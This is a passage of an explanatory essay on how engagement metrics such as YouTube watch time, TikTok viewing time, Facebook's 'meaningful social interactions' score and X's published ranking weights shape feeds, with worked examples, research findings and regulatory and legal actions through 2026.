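Later that year YouTube's leaders set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, roughly ten times the level at the time. They reached it in October 2016. Goodrow tells the story in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018), a book in praise of ambitious numerical targets, so the account is favorable, but he is unusually frank about the reasoning. When someone searched for how to tie a bow tie, he wanted YouTube to rank a ten-minute video full of jokes, which might or might not leave the viewer able to tie one, above a one-minute video that taught it clearly.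 He held that people are happier, by definition, watching several minutes of a long video than all of a short one. If that is true by definition, watch time has become the goal instead of a proxy, and no evidence about viewers could count against it.

YouTube did not always follow the watch-time metric. Goodrow recalls that it stopped recommending some tabloid-style videos with shocking thumbnails, although this reduced watch time by about half a percent in the first weeks. Within a few months, watch time in those categories had recovered and grown. The proxy and the goal eventually aligned, but a team that looked only at the first weeks' figures would have reversed the decision.

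### How the ranking model learned to predict minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, describes the system of that period. The ranking model learned from records of which videos YouTube had shown to which users, whether the users clicked, and how long they watched if they did.

A standard method for such data, logistic regression, estimates the odds of a click, which are the number of clicks divided by the number of times people ignored the video. Covington and colleagues changed one thing. They gave each clicked showing a weight equal to its viewing time and left every ignored showing with a weight of 1. The model then learns

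odds = total time watched ÷ number of ignored showings

Expected watch time per showing is total watch time divided by all showings. When clicks are rare, nearly all showings are ignored, so dividing by ignored showings alone gives almost the same figure. In an invented example, 20% of people click a one-minute video, 5% click a twelve-minute video, and everyone who clicks watches to the end.

| For every 1,000 showings | One-minute video | Twelve-minute video |
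|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 200 | 50 |
| Minutes watched | 200 | 600 |
| Ignored showings | 800 | 950 |
| Learned odds | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Expected minutes per showing | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The short video ranks first by clicks, with four times as many as the other video, but second by watch time, with a third as much. The learned odds are a little too high for both videos, and more so for the one with more clicks, but they put the videos in the right order.

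The table does not show whether viewers regretted watching. Someone who learned to tie a bow tie in one minute adds 1 to the total, while someone who watched for twelve minutes and later wished they had gone to bed adds 12. Uploaders can also raise the new proxy by padding their videos, which can then collect more minutes than concise ones.

Covington and colleagues had more direct evidence of what people thought of a video, including thumbs up and down and in-product surveys, but they trained on viewing data because there was far more of it. They also kept adjusting the final ranking formula based on live experiments, so it depended mainly, but not necessarily entirely, on expected watch time.

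### Surveys and several objectives at once

YouTube later added a measure it called "valued watchtime". The company asks a sample of viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as valued only if they give it four or five. For viewers who give no rating, it uses predicted answers of the kind Stray and colleagues describe.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranker at YouTube in which one model makes several predictions about each candidate video. Some predict engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and others predict satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. The system raises each prediction to a power, which serves as its weight and is set by hand by engineers, and then multiplies the results.

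The weight given to satisfaction can decide which video ranks higher. Take a simplified score of predicted minutes × (chance of a high rating)^w. Video A has 12 predicted minutes and a 20% chance of a high rating, and video B has 6 minutes and an 80% chance. With w at 1, B ranks higher, by 4.8 to 2.4. With w at 0.25, A ranks higher, by 8.0 to 5.7. A company using either weight could truthfully say that its system takes satisfaction into account.

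In its guidance for creators, YouTube says its recommendations aim to help people find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. It doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much watch time still matters. In March 2025 it also changed the public view count on Shorts, its short vertical videos, to include every time a video starts to play, however briefly. YouTube had learned in 2012 that rewarding raw views causes problems, and it uses the stricter old count, now called "engaged views", to calculate what creators earn.

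Surveys are an improvement because viewers rate videos directly, so the platform doesn't have to infer their opinions from behaviour. But each rating covers only one video. A viewer might honestly give four stars to each of ten videos and still regret the two hours spent watching them, and the ratings wouldn't record that regret.

### Whether recommendations lead people to extreme videos

Critics of watch time also feared that it would favour ever more extreme political videos, because outrage keeps people watching. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, those that come close to breaking its rules. It later reported that Americans were spending 70% less time, on average, watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube calculated that figure itself, using its own definition of "borderline".

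Since then, the system has been studied mostly by independent researchers. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans. A small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of alternative and extremist channels. These viewers tended to subscribe to the channels or reach them through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw a recommendation for an extremist channel, and rarely followed one.

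Browsing records can't fully separate what the software offers from what the person was looking for. Automated accounts help because their only tastes are those the researchers give them. Haroon, Wojcieszak, Chhabra and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system*. Partisan accounts received videos that matched their politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer the further they followed the recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme along the way, but a growing share came from channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels. More than a third of the accounts encountered at least one such video, although the share never exceeded 2.5%.

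Testing YouTube with an account that has no tastes doesn't show what a real user would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian, Rivera-Lanas and colleagues (2024) estimated this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Their bots first repeated a real user's viewing history. Some then kept copying the user, while others used a fixed rule to choose among YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users did, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, though the home page changed more slowly.

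*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 people, on whether slanted recommendations change people's minds. Participants watched real videos on a site built to resemble YouTube, where the researchers had altered real recommendations to be either balanced or slanted. Across more than 130,000 altered recommendations, they found limited effects on participants' policy views. Liu and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof has shifted to those who claim that the algorithm polarises people.

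That seems fair for the strong claim that a few sessions of slanted recommendations will radicalise an ordinary viewer. The experiments were short, though, and years of daily use could have different effects. The other studies used data from after the 2019 changes, so they can't show what the ranker did while YouTube was aiming for a billion hours. Maximising watch time could also cause problems other than political extremity. For example, viewers might wish they had watched less, and these results don't show how many do.

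Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) came closer to measuring unwanted viewing. Among 22,722 volunteers, it compared the recommendations of those who used YouTube's controls with the recommendations of those given a version that did nothing. Pressing "not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations similar to the rejected video, and blocking the whole channel prevented 43%.

### The proceedings against TikTok

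TikTok's main feed, For You, depends even less on explicit choices. It plays one short video after another, so users don't have to pick from a menu, and even someone who never taps anything leaves a record of how long they watched each video.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened an investigation of TikTok under the Digital Services Act on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026). The act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take effective measures against them. The Commission has since published preliminary findings on several parts of the case. TikTok may contest these accusations, and the Commission has made no final decision on addictive design or the feed.

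On 6 February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender. It argued in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode", which resembles the impulsive self described by Kleinberg and colleagues. It also objected that TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission considered TikTok's timers too easy to dismiss and said its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. A Commission spokesperson said in *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (European Commission, 2026) that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. TikTok called the findings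 "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Stokel-Walker for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). By early March the Commission had still not published the findings in full (Verfassungsblog, 2026), so outsiders couldn't easily judge between the two.

American court cases have made some of TikTok's internal documents public. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares these with the company's reports to the EU. It cites internal studies in which 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. TikTok could therefore measure night-time use, at least in the United States.

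The same documents show that TikTok's leadership approved tools to help people manage their screen time on the condition that the tools reduced use by no more than 5% among groups such as minors and excessive users. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app. A 5% cut would remove about 12 minutes, leaving a teenager at that level with about 3 hours and 50 minutes. The condition protected the proxy, viewing time, from tools meant to correct its effects, whereas a constraint in a logistics plan protects something valuable from the objective.

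One of the plaintiffs' experts also contends that half of the former users in an internal study cited time management as an issue. This roughly matches Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which engagement doesn't drop until the user quits. But most of this material comes from one side of a lawsuit, some of it is several years old, and Chapman and Steinberg note that the defendants say they have not yet had a full opportunity to present other evidence.

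### Viewing time itself comes under attack

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's recommender. Its statement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reported that an official told reporters the case was "addressing a business model".

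Investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, since the alleged harm comes from repetition. One video about what somebody eats in a day is harmless, but several hundred in a row may not be, especially for a teenager with an eating disorder. This differs from the claim researchers tested on YouTube, because the Commission could be right even if the feed doesn't become more extreme or change anyone's opinions. Asked about radicalisation, an official said the inquiry had focused on mental health because the evidence there was strongest, according to Mitk.am's Armenian-language report *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026).

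TikTok has safeguards against repetition. "Dispersion" spaces out videos on sensitive themes, and users can refresh the feed or press a "not interested" button. The Commission's preliminary view is that none of these works well enough. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission says the button fails because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit choice.

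For example, suppose a ranker adds one point to a theme's score for every second of viewing and subtracts 100 for every tap on "not interested". A girl taps the button once on a weight-loss video. Over the next few days the feed shows her twenty more, and she watches each for 15 seconds. Her viewing adds 300 points and her tap removes 100, so the theme's score ends up 200 points higher than before she tapped.

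The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, make its controls easier to use, test the algorithm regularly and stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations. The last change goes much further than a timer or a dispersion rule. Those try to limit the harm while the ranker still favours whatever people will watch longest, and a dispersion rule also requires somebody to identify each harmful theme first. If TikTok removed viewing time from the weighted sum that typically ranks a feed, a video would no longer score higher directly because people watch it for longer.

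Without viewing time, TikTok's ranker would rely more on other signals, which have faults of their own. Likes also measure engagement, and someone in distress may like the videos that make things worse. Many people rarely tap anything, so a ranker without viewing time would have little data on them. Stated preferences can mislead too, because a person with an eating disorder might ask for more weight-loss videos. YouTube adopted watch time because clicks were easy to exploit. The Commission's suggestion would remove the errors that viewing time causes, but whether users end up better off depends on what TikTok replaces it with.

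The act gives every user the option of a feed without personalisation. Only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to one unnamed official cited by Mitk.am. TikTok had 178 million monthly users in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today's *TikTok publishes latest EU usage, enforcement data*, so if the percentage refers to them, about 356,000 people have switched. The other 99.8% may be content, but they may also not know about the option, never change a default, or want a personalised feed that responds when they say no. The figure can't distinguish between these explanations. Treating it as proof that users are content would infer a preference from behaviour, which is the step in dispute.

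TikTok's own evidence for its safeguards has a similar weakness. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk assessment, which rates the remaining risk from this kind of use as medium and supports that rating with counts of removed videos. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok has no reason to remove, so those counts don't show whether a user is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. The assessment also reports that 2.6 million EU users had filtered out keywords or hashtags, but it doesn't measure what their feeds looked like afterwards.

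Martin relays a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review, which revealed that the company had kept about 10% of users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. Comparing that group with other users could give better evidence of how much the changes helped.

Goodhart's law applies to the Commission's tests too, so it keeps its methods secret to prevent platforms from tuning their systems to pass. This secrecy also makes it harder for anyone else to check the results. TikTok said in Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture", and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

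As of early November 2026, the case is still open. TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence, reply, and offer changes that might settle the matter, as it did over advertising transparency in December 2025. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. It has not yet fined TikTok under these rules, and earlier cases have taken a year or more after the preliminary stage. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that the Commission also accused Meta of addictive design in July. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. A platform could comply by adding one other signal with a very small weight.

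## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score and the cases against Meta

In 2018, Facebook tried to make News Feed, its main page of ranked posts, depend less on time spent. That January, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The head of News Feed explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that Facebook would put friends and family ahead of public content and favour posts likely to start a conversation, such as a friend's request for advice.

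People plausibly want conversation with friends for its own sake, unlike minutes watched. Zuckerberg predicted that people would spend less time on the site. Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had cut that time by roughly 5% by the end of January.

The company also had a less public motive. Internal documents reported by Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* show that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017, that people were writing fewer posts of their own, and that staff feared users would eventually leave. The new score therefore had to both improve people's lives and reverse a decline in engagement. In a training video, one employee argued that the two went together, because people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, however, users leave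 only after engagement has peaked, which is a reason to doubt this argument.

### How the score worked

Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN report by Metz, gives the weights for the first half of 2018 from an internal note.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
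| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two accounts largely agree, except that Hagey and Horwitz put an RSVP at 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly words). Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

A comment such as "congrats!" was too short to pass the length test, but most arguments passed. A five-word insult from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like.

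The team had little more than a month to choose these numbers. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. But if exchanges between friends counted in full, closeness could change a score by a factor of only about three, while the type of interaction could change it by a factor of thirty.

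Facebook also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. A weight could therefore be high because an interaction mattered to people or because it kept them posting. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the survey work seemed limited, because the note doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

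### Posting for comments and reshares

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook executive that divisive posts were doing best. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed, while its list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant and came from a stranger, the comments alone were worth 144,000 points, the same as 144,000 likes at their basic value.

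Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But an internal Facebook analysis that November supported him. The researcher found that more negative comments on posts linking to BuzzFeed led to more clicks. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

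A part of the formula called "downstream MSI" also raised a post's rank if Facebook predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a viewer has a 3% chance of writing a significant comment on a friend's baby photo and the same chance of writing one on a rumour. Each post earns 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 points. The viewer also has a 2% chance of resharing the rumour, and each reshare produces five significant comments from other people. Leaving aside closeness and the points for the reshare itself, this adds 0.02 × 5 × 30 = 3 points. The rumour then scores 3.9 and the photo 0.9, although the viewer is equally likely to write a significant comment on either.

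Political parties adapted too. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had shifted from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

These are the parties' own explanations, and a party that campaigns negatively has a reason to blame Facebook. Outside data are also hard to interpret. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but the clashes could have caused much of the increase.

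American Republicans complained that the change was hurting them. Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's digital strategist in 2016, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover for reducing the spread of conservative videos. Research described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* suggests the opposite, at least for local parties. Total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought the ranking change might be responsible but said it was hard to be sure.

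### What Facebook's own staff found

By the company's usual measures, MSI worked at first. Tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but a 2019 note cited by Metz lists time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that rose. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook.

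Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. They did find posts from close connections more meaningful, but according to Hagey and Horwitz, the formula's reward for comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. The surveys are some evidence for the strong version of Goodhart's law, but Hagey and Horwitz don't report how large the decline was, and a worse feed doesn't necessarily mean lower well-being.

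The score also worked differently from country to country. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on it was reducing daily Android users in India, and by September the company was using a mix of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. Staff noted that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, but at that time every reaction had the same weight everywhere. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

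One employee thought the problem was ranking itself, not just the weights. In *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe the employee's 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?". The employee argued that when a feed hides dull posts, people have little reason not to accept distant acquaintances as friends, so they collect friends they don't much care about and become less willing to share personal news with them. If so, ranking also weakens the signal of closeness that MSI relied on. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

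A further problem was that the ranking score had no upper limit. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post article on the leaked documents, that the average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached as high as a billion. When Facebook judged a post harmful, it could cut the score in half, which was usually enough to push the post far down the feed. A post with a score of a billion would still be at the top after that cut, and would have needed about 21 halvings to reach an ordinary score. The penalty therefore failed on the harmful posts that most needed it, those with the rare, enormous scores that make a proxy dangerous under strong selection.

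### The angry reaction and other fixes

Facebook's reaction emojis ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") take slightly more effort than a like, so its engineers treated them as a stronger signal. From 2017, each reaction counted as much as five likes. Facebook lowered the weight to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

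Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Post for focusing on anger when all five reactions had the same weight. The objection is fair, and it makes the case a clearer example of a proxy going wrong, because Facebook could reward posts that made people angry without wanting angry users. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show dislike, although doing so would make Facebook show them more such posts.

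Anger was also the rarest reaction, with 429 million clicks a week in a 2020 document, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry clicks would have made up less than 2% of the points from all three. They mattered because, as Facebook's data scientists found, they were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

After Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity didn't change. So by 2020, at least, the weight was making feeds worse without increasing activity. Merrill and Oremus don't give the size of these effects. In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting one-character comments, which people had been able to use to game the system. A comment containing only a full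 stop could add as much to a post's score as 15 likes.

Other proposals had mixed fates.

| Date | Proposal | Facebook's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Demote posts with disproportionately many angry reactions | Adopted it, but the documents don't show the effect |
| 2019 | Give some reactions less weight than others worldwide | Dropped it at the last minute |
| Spring 2020 | Reduce downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Adopted it after tests showed less false content |
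| April 2020 | Extend that change to other subjects | Declined to apply it broadly |
| January 2021 | Cap the weight on live video at 60, down from as much as 600 | Adopted it after the Capitol riot |
| August 2021 | Give predicted comments and shares less weight for political posts | Gradually expanded its tests |

The April 2020 decision is the most revealing. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, wrote after briefing Zuckerberg that he was open to testing the change but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for meaningful contact between people, but a proposal to make the feed less harmful now had to avoid lowering it, much as TikTok's screen-time tools had to avoid reducing viewing time.

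Facebook disputes that the formula did great social damage. Its spokesman Andy Stone said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because earlier versions of the ranking had also counted likes, comments and shares.

The company later tried reducing news and political content as a whole. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined more than five million posts from 40 American news organisations and concluded that the ranking changes had substantially reduced the visibility of news. Facebook ended this policy in January 2025. Demoting a whole subject avoids the need to detect outrage, but it also reduces the readership of careful reporting.

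### Experiments during the 2020 election

If the ranking formula made people more hostile to their political opponents, switching it off might make them less so. Academics and Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, tested this around the 2020 American election. Meta funded the work and supplied some co-authors, but it could not censor the findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say on what they wrote. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes the two experiments led by the political scientist Andrew Guess, each lasting about three months.

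*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. The researchers gave a random group a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the others with the usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil. The chronological feed did not significantly change their political knowledge or attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

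*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random part of another group of about 23,000 Facebook users. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less. Again the researchers found no effect on political attitudes, but these users knew less about the news. Guess explained that more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Facebook's staff that reshares carried too much misinformation.

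A third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the content 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about one-third. It found no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes studied.

These results count against the idea that a few months of Facebook's ranking makes an individual user much more partisan. They are weaker evidence about MSI's effect on politics as a whole, because the experiments changed the feeds of selected users while publishers and parties kept writing for everyone else. A Polish party that had turned negative to suit the algorithm would have sent the same posts to people in both groups, so comparing the groups can't reveal the effect of that change. The chronological experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of MSI, because it replaced the whole ranking system.

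Two leaders of the project, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* that they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same. The test may have been too short, or the platforms may have been around too long for a brief change to matter. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a later seven-week experiment on X in which moving people from a chronological to a ranked feed did shift their opinions in a conservative direction, but left affective polarisation unchanged.

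### The dispute over emergency measures

Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed, known internally as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the ranking these experiments treated as usual was somewhat different from normal. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the chronological-feed study did not report these changes. Readers of that study might conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation, when the study had tested an unusually strict version.

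Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% while the measures were in place. The original study had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content, as a share of the feed, in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological share is set to 100, the ranked share is 59.1, and undoing a 24% cut raises it to 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. The gap then shrinks from 41% to roughly 22%. This indicates only the possible scale of the effect, because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and their periods don't match exactly. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a surge of election misinformation could have affected their estimate.

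The original authors replied that their results had always been a comparison with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their overall conclusions stood. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said the researchers had not discussed the emergency changes widely. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

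The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more directly than the finding about attitudes. It also exposes a problem for any outside test, which is that a company that knows it is being studied could improve its feed until the study ends. Researchers normally register their plans before an experiment, but platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues raise such temporary changes as a possibility and do not accuse Meta of having made them.

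### Lawsuits over addictive design

Most of the recent legal pressure on Meta concerns children and the time they spend on its platforms. Meta and YouTube lost a case in Los Angeles in March 2026, and Meta lost another at trial to New Mexico the same year. On 10 July the European Commission accused Meta of breaking the Digital Services Act through the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram (Moon, 2026, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). The accusation is still preliminary, like the one against TikTok.

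In August 2026 a case against Meta brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to federal trial in Oakland, California. The states said that Meta used infinite scroll, notifications, visible "like" counts and personalised recommendations to keep children online, and misled parents about the risks. Meta denied this, saying that it had invested heavily in protecting young users and that social media addiction was not a formally recognised psychiatric condition. About a week into the trial, Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) notes that Texas reached a separate agreement. New Mexico and Florida were the only states left out.

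Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement ended the trial without a verdict. The company will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, plus $5.3 billion if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar protections and also make payments. The full $18 billion is about 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. When the parties announced the deal, it still needed the court's approval, according to Arab News.

Anadolu Agency sets out the main terms for users under 18:

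- a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which parents can extend and which doesn't include direct messages
- a default block on feeds and most other features, except messaging, from midnight to 6 a.m.
- silence for most push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours
- a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, and reminders after 60 and 90 minutes in a day
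- hidden "like" and reaction counts by default
- the option of a chronological feed of accounts they follow, which parents using Meta's supervision tools can make the default
- the option to turn off autoplay, which parents can make compulsory

The exemption for messages resembles the distinction Zuckerberg drew in 2018 between talking to friends and passively consuming posts. Unlike the "meaningful social interactions" score, it doesn't require anyone to decide how many likes a conversation should count for.

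The settlement keeps personalised ranking. In logistics terms, it adds constraints but leaves the objective function largely unchanged. A teenager who used to spend four hours a day on Instagram may now spend two, but the ranker can still choose posts in much the same way during that time. The chronological feed removes that ranking for anyone who uses it, but teenagers or their parents will have to choose it. In the 2020 experiment, researchers assigned some people a chronological feed, and those people spent less time online but saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

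If Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable protections, Meta's limit will change to 60 minutes on each of its platforms, and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The daily limit would be stricter for someone who uses only Instagram, but a teenager who splits two hours equally between Facebook and Instagram could continue to do so if they stopped by 10 p.m.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years and assess how well the safety features work. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, welcomed the deal as a milestone but told reporters that it "allows Meta to define harm". He compared the time limit to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts" compared with the harm. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group,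 wants Congress to make the protections permanent and apply them to every platform.

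## Engagement ranking on X compared with what users say they value

Outsiders know Facebook's ranking weights mostly from leaked documents, but X, called Twitter until July 2023, has published its own. Independent researchers have also asked X's users which posts they want to see and what matters to them in life. This makes it possible to compare the engagement proxy with separate evidence of what users value.

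### What the published weights favour

Twitter released much of its ranking code in spring 2023, along with a weight for each action its model predicted. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports an early interpretation by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. In his reading, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author responded to was worth 75 retweets. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a later set of weights, with a like at 0.5, a retweet at 1 and a reply at 13.5, which is half the reply's earlier weight but still equal to 27 likes.

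The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* approved of two features of the 2023 formula: it gave a high weight to negative feedback such as "not interested", and it apparently ignored how long someone would pause on a post while scrolling. The institute also warned that platforms change their weights often, so a published list soon goes out of date. X later moved to a new ranking system and released code for it in January 2026. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* complained that the company had not kept the earlier code current, although its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to.

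X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code, explains that the model makes about sixty predictions for each post. Copying a link to the post had a weight of 20, replying 5, liking 0.5 and reporting the post −234. Each second of predicted viewing added 0.004, so pausing on a post now counted slightly.

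The weights apply to predictions about one particular viewer, not to counts of what other people have done, so many people were wrong to conclude from these figures that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights also compensate for how rare some actions are, so X doesn't necessarily consider a reply ten times as valuable as a like, even though its weight is ten times as large.

The formula can still put a post that annoys someone above a post they would enjoy. Suppose a user follows an old friend and a columnist they can't stand. The friend posts a holiday photo, and the columnist posts an insult to the user's political party. The model predicts a 20% chance that the user will like the photo and a 0.5% chance that they will reply to it. For the insult, it predicts a 1% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If only likes and replies count, the scores are as follows.

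| Weights | Photo | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (like 0.5, reply 13.5) | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| August 2026 (like 0.5, reply 5) | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| August 2026, if the friend also follows the user | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The insult scores much higher than the photo under the 2023 weights, even though the user is twenty times as likely to like the photo. It scores only slightly higher under the August 2026 weights.

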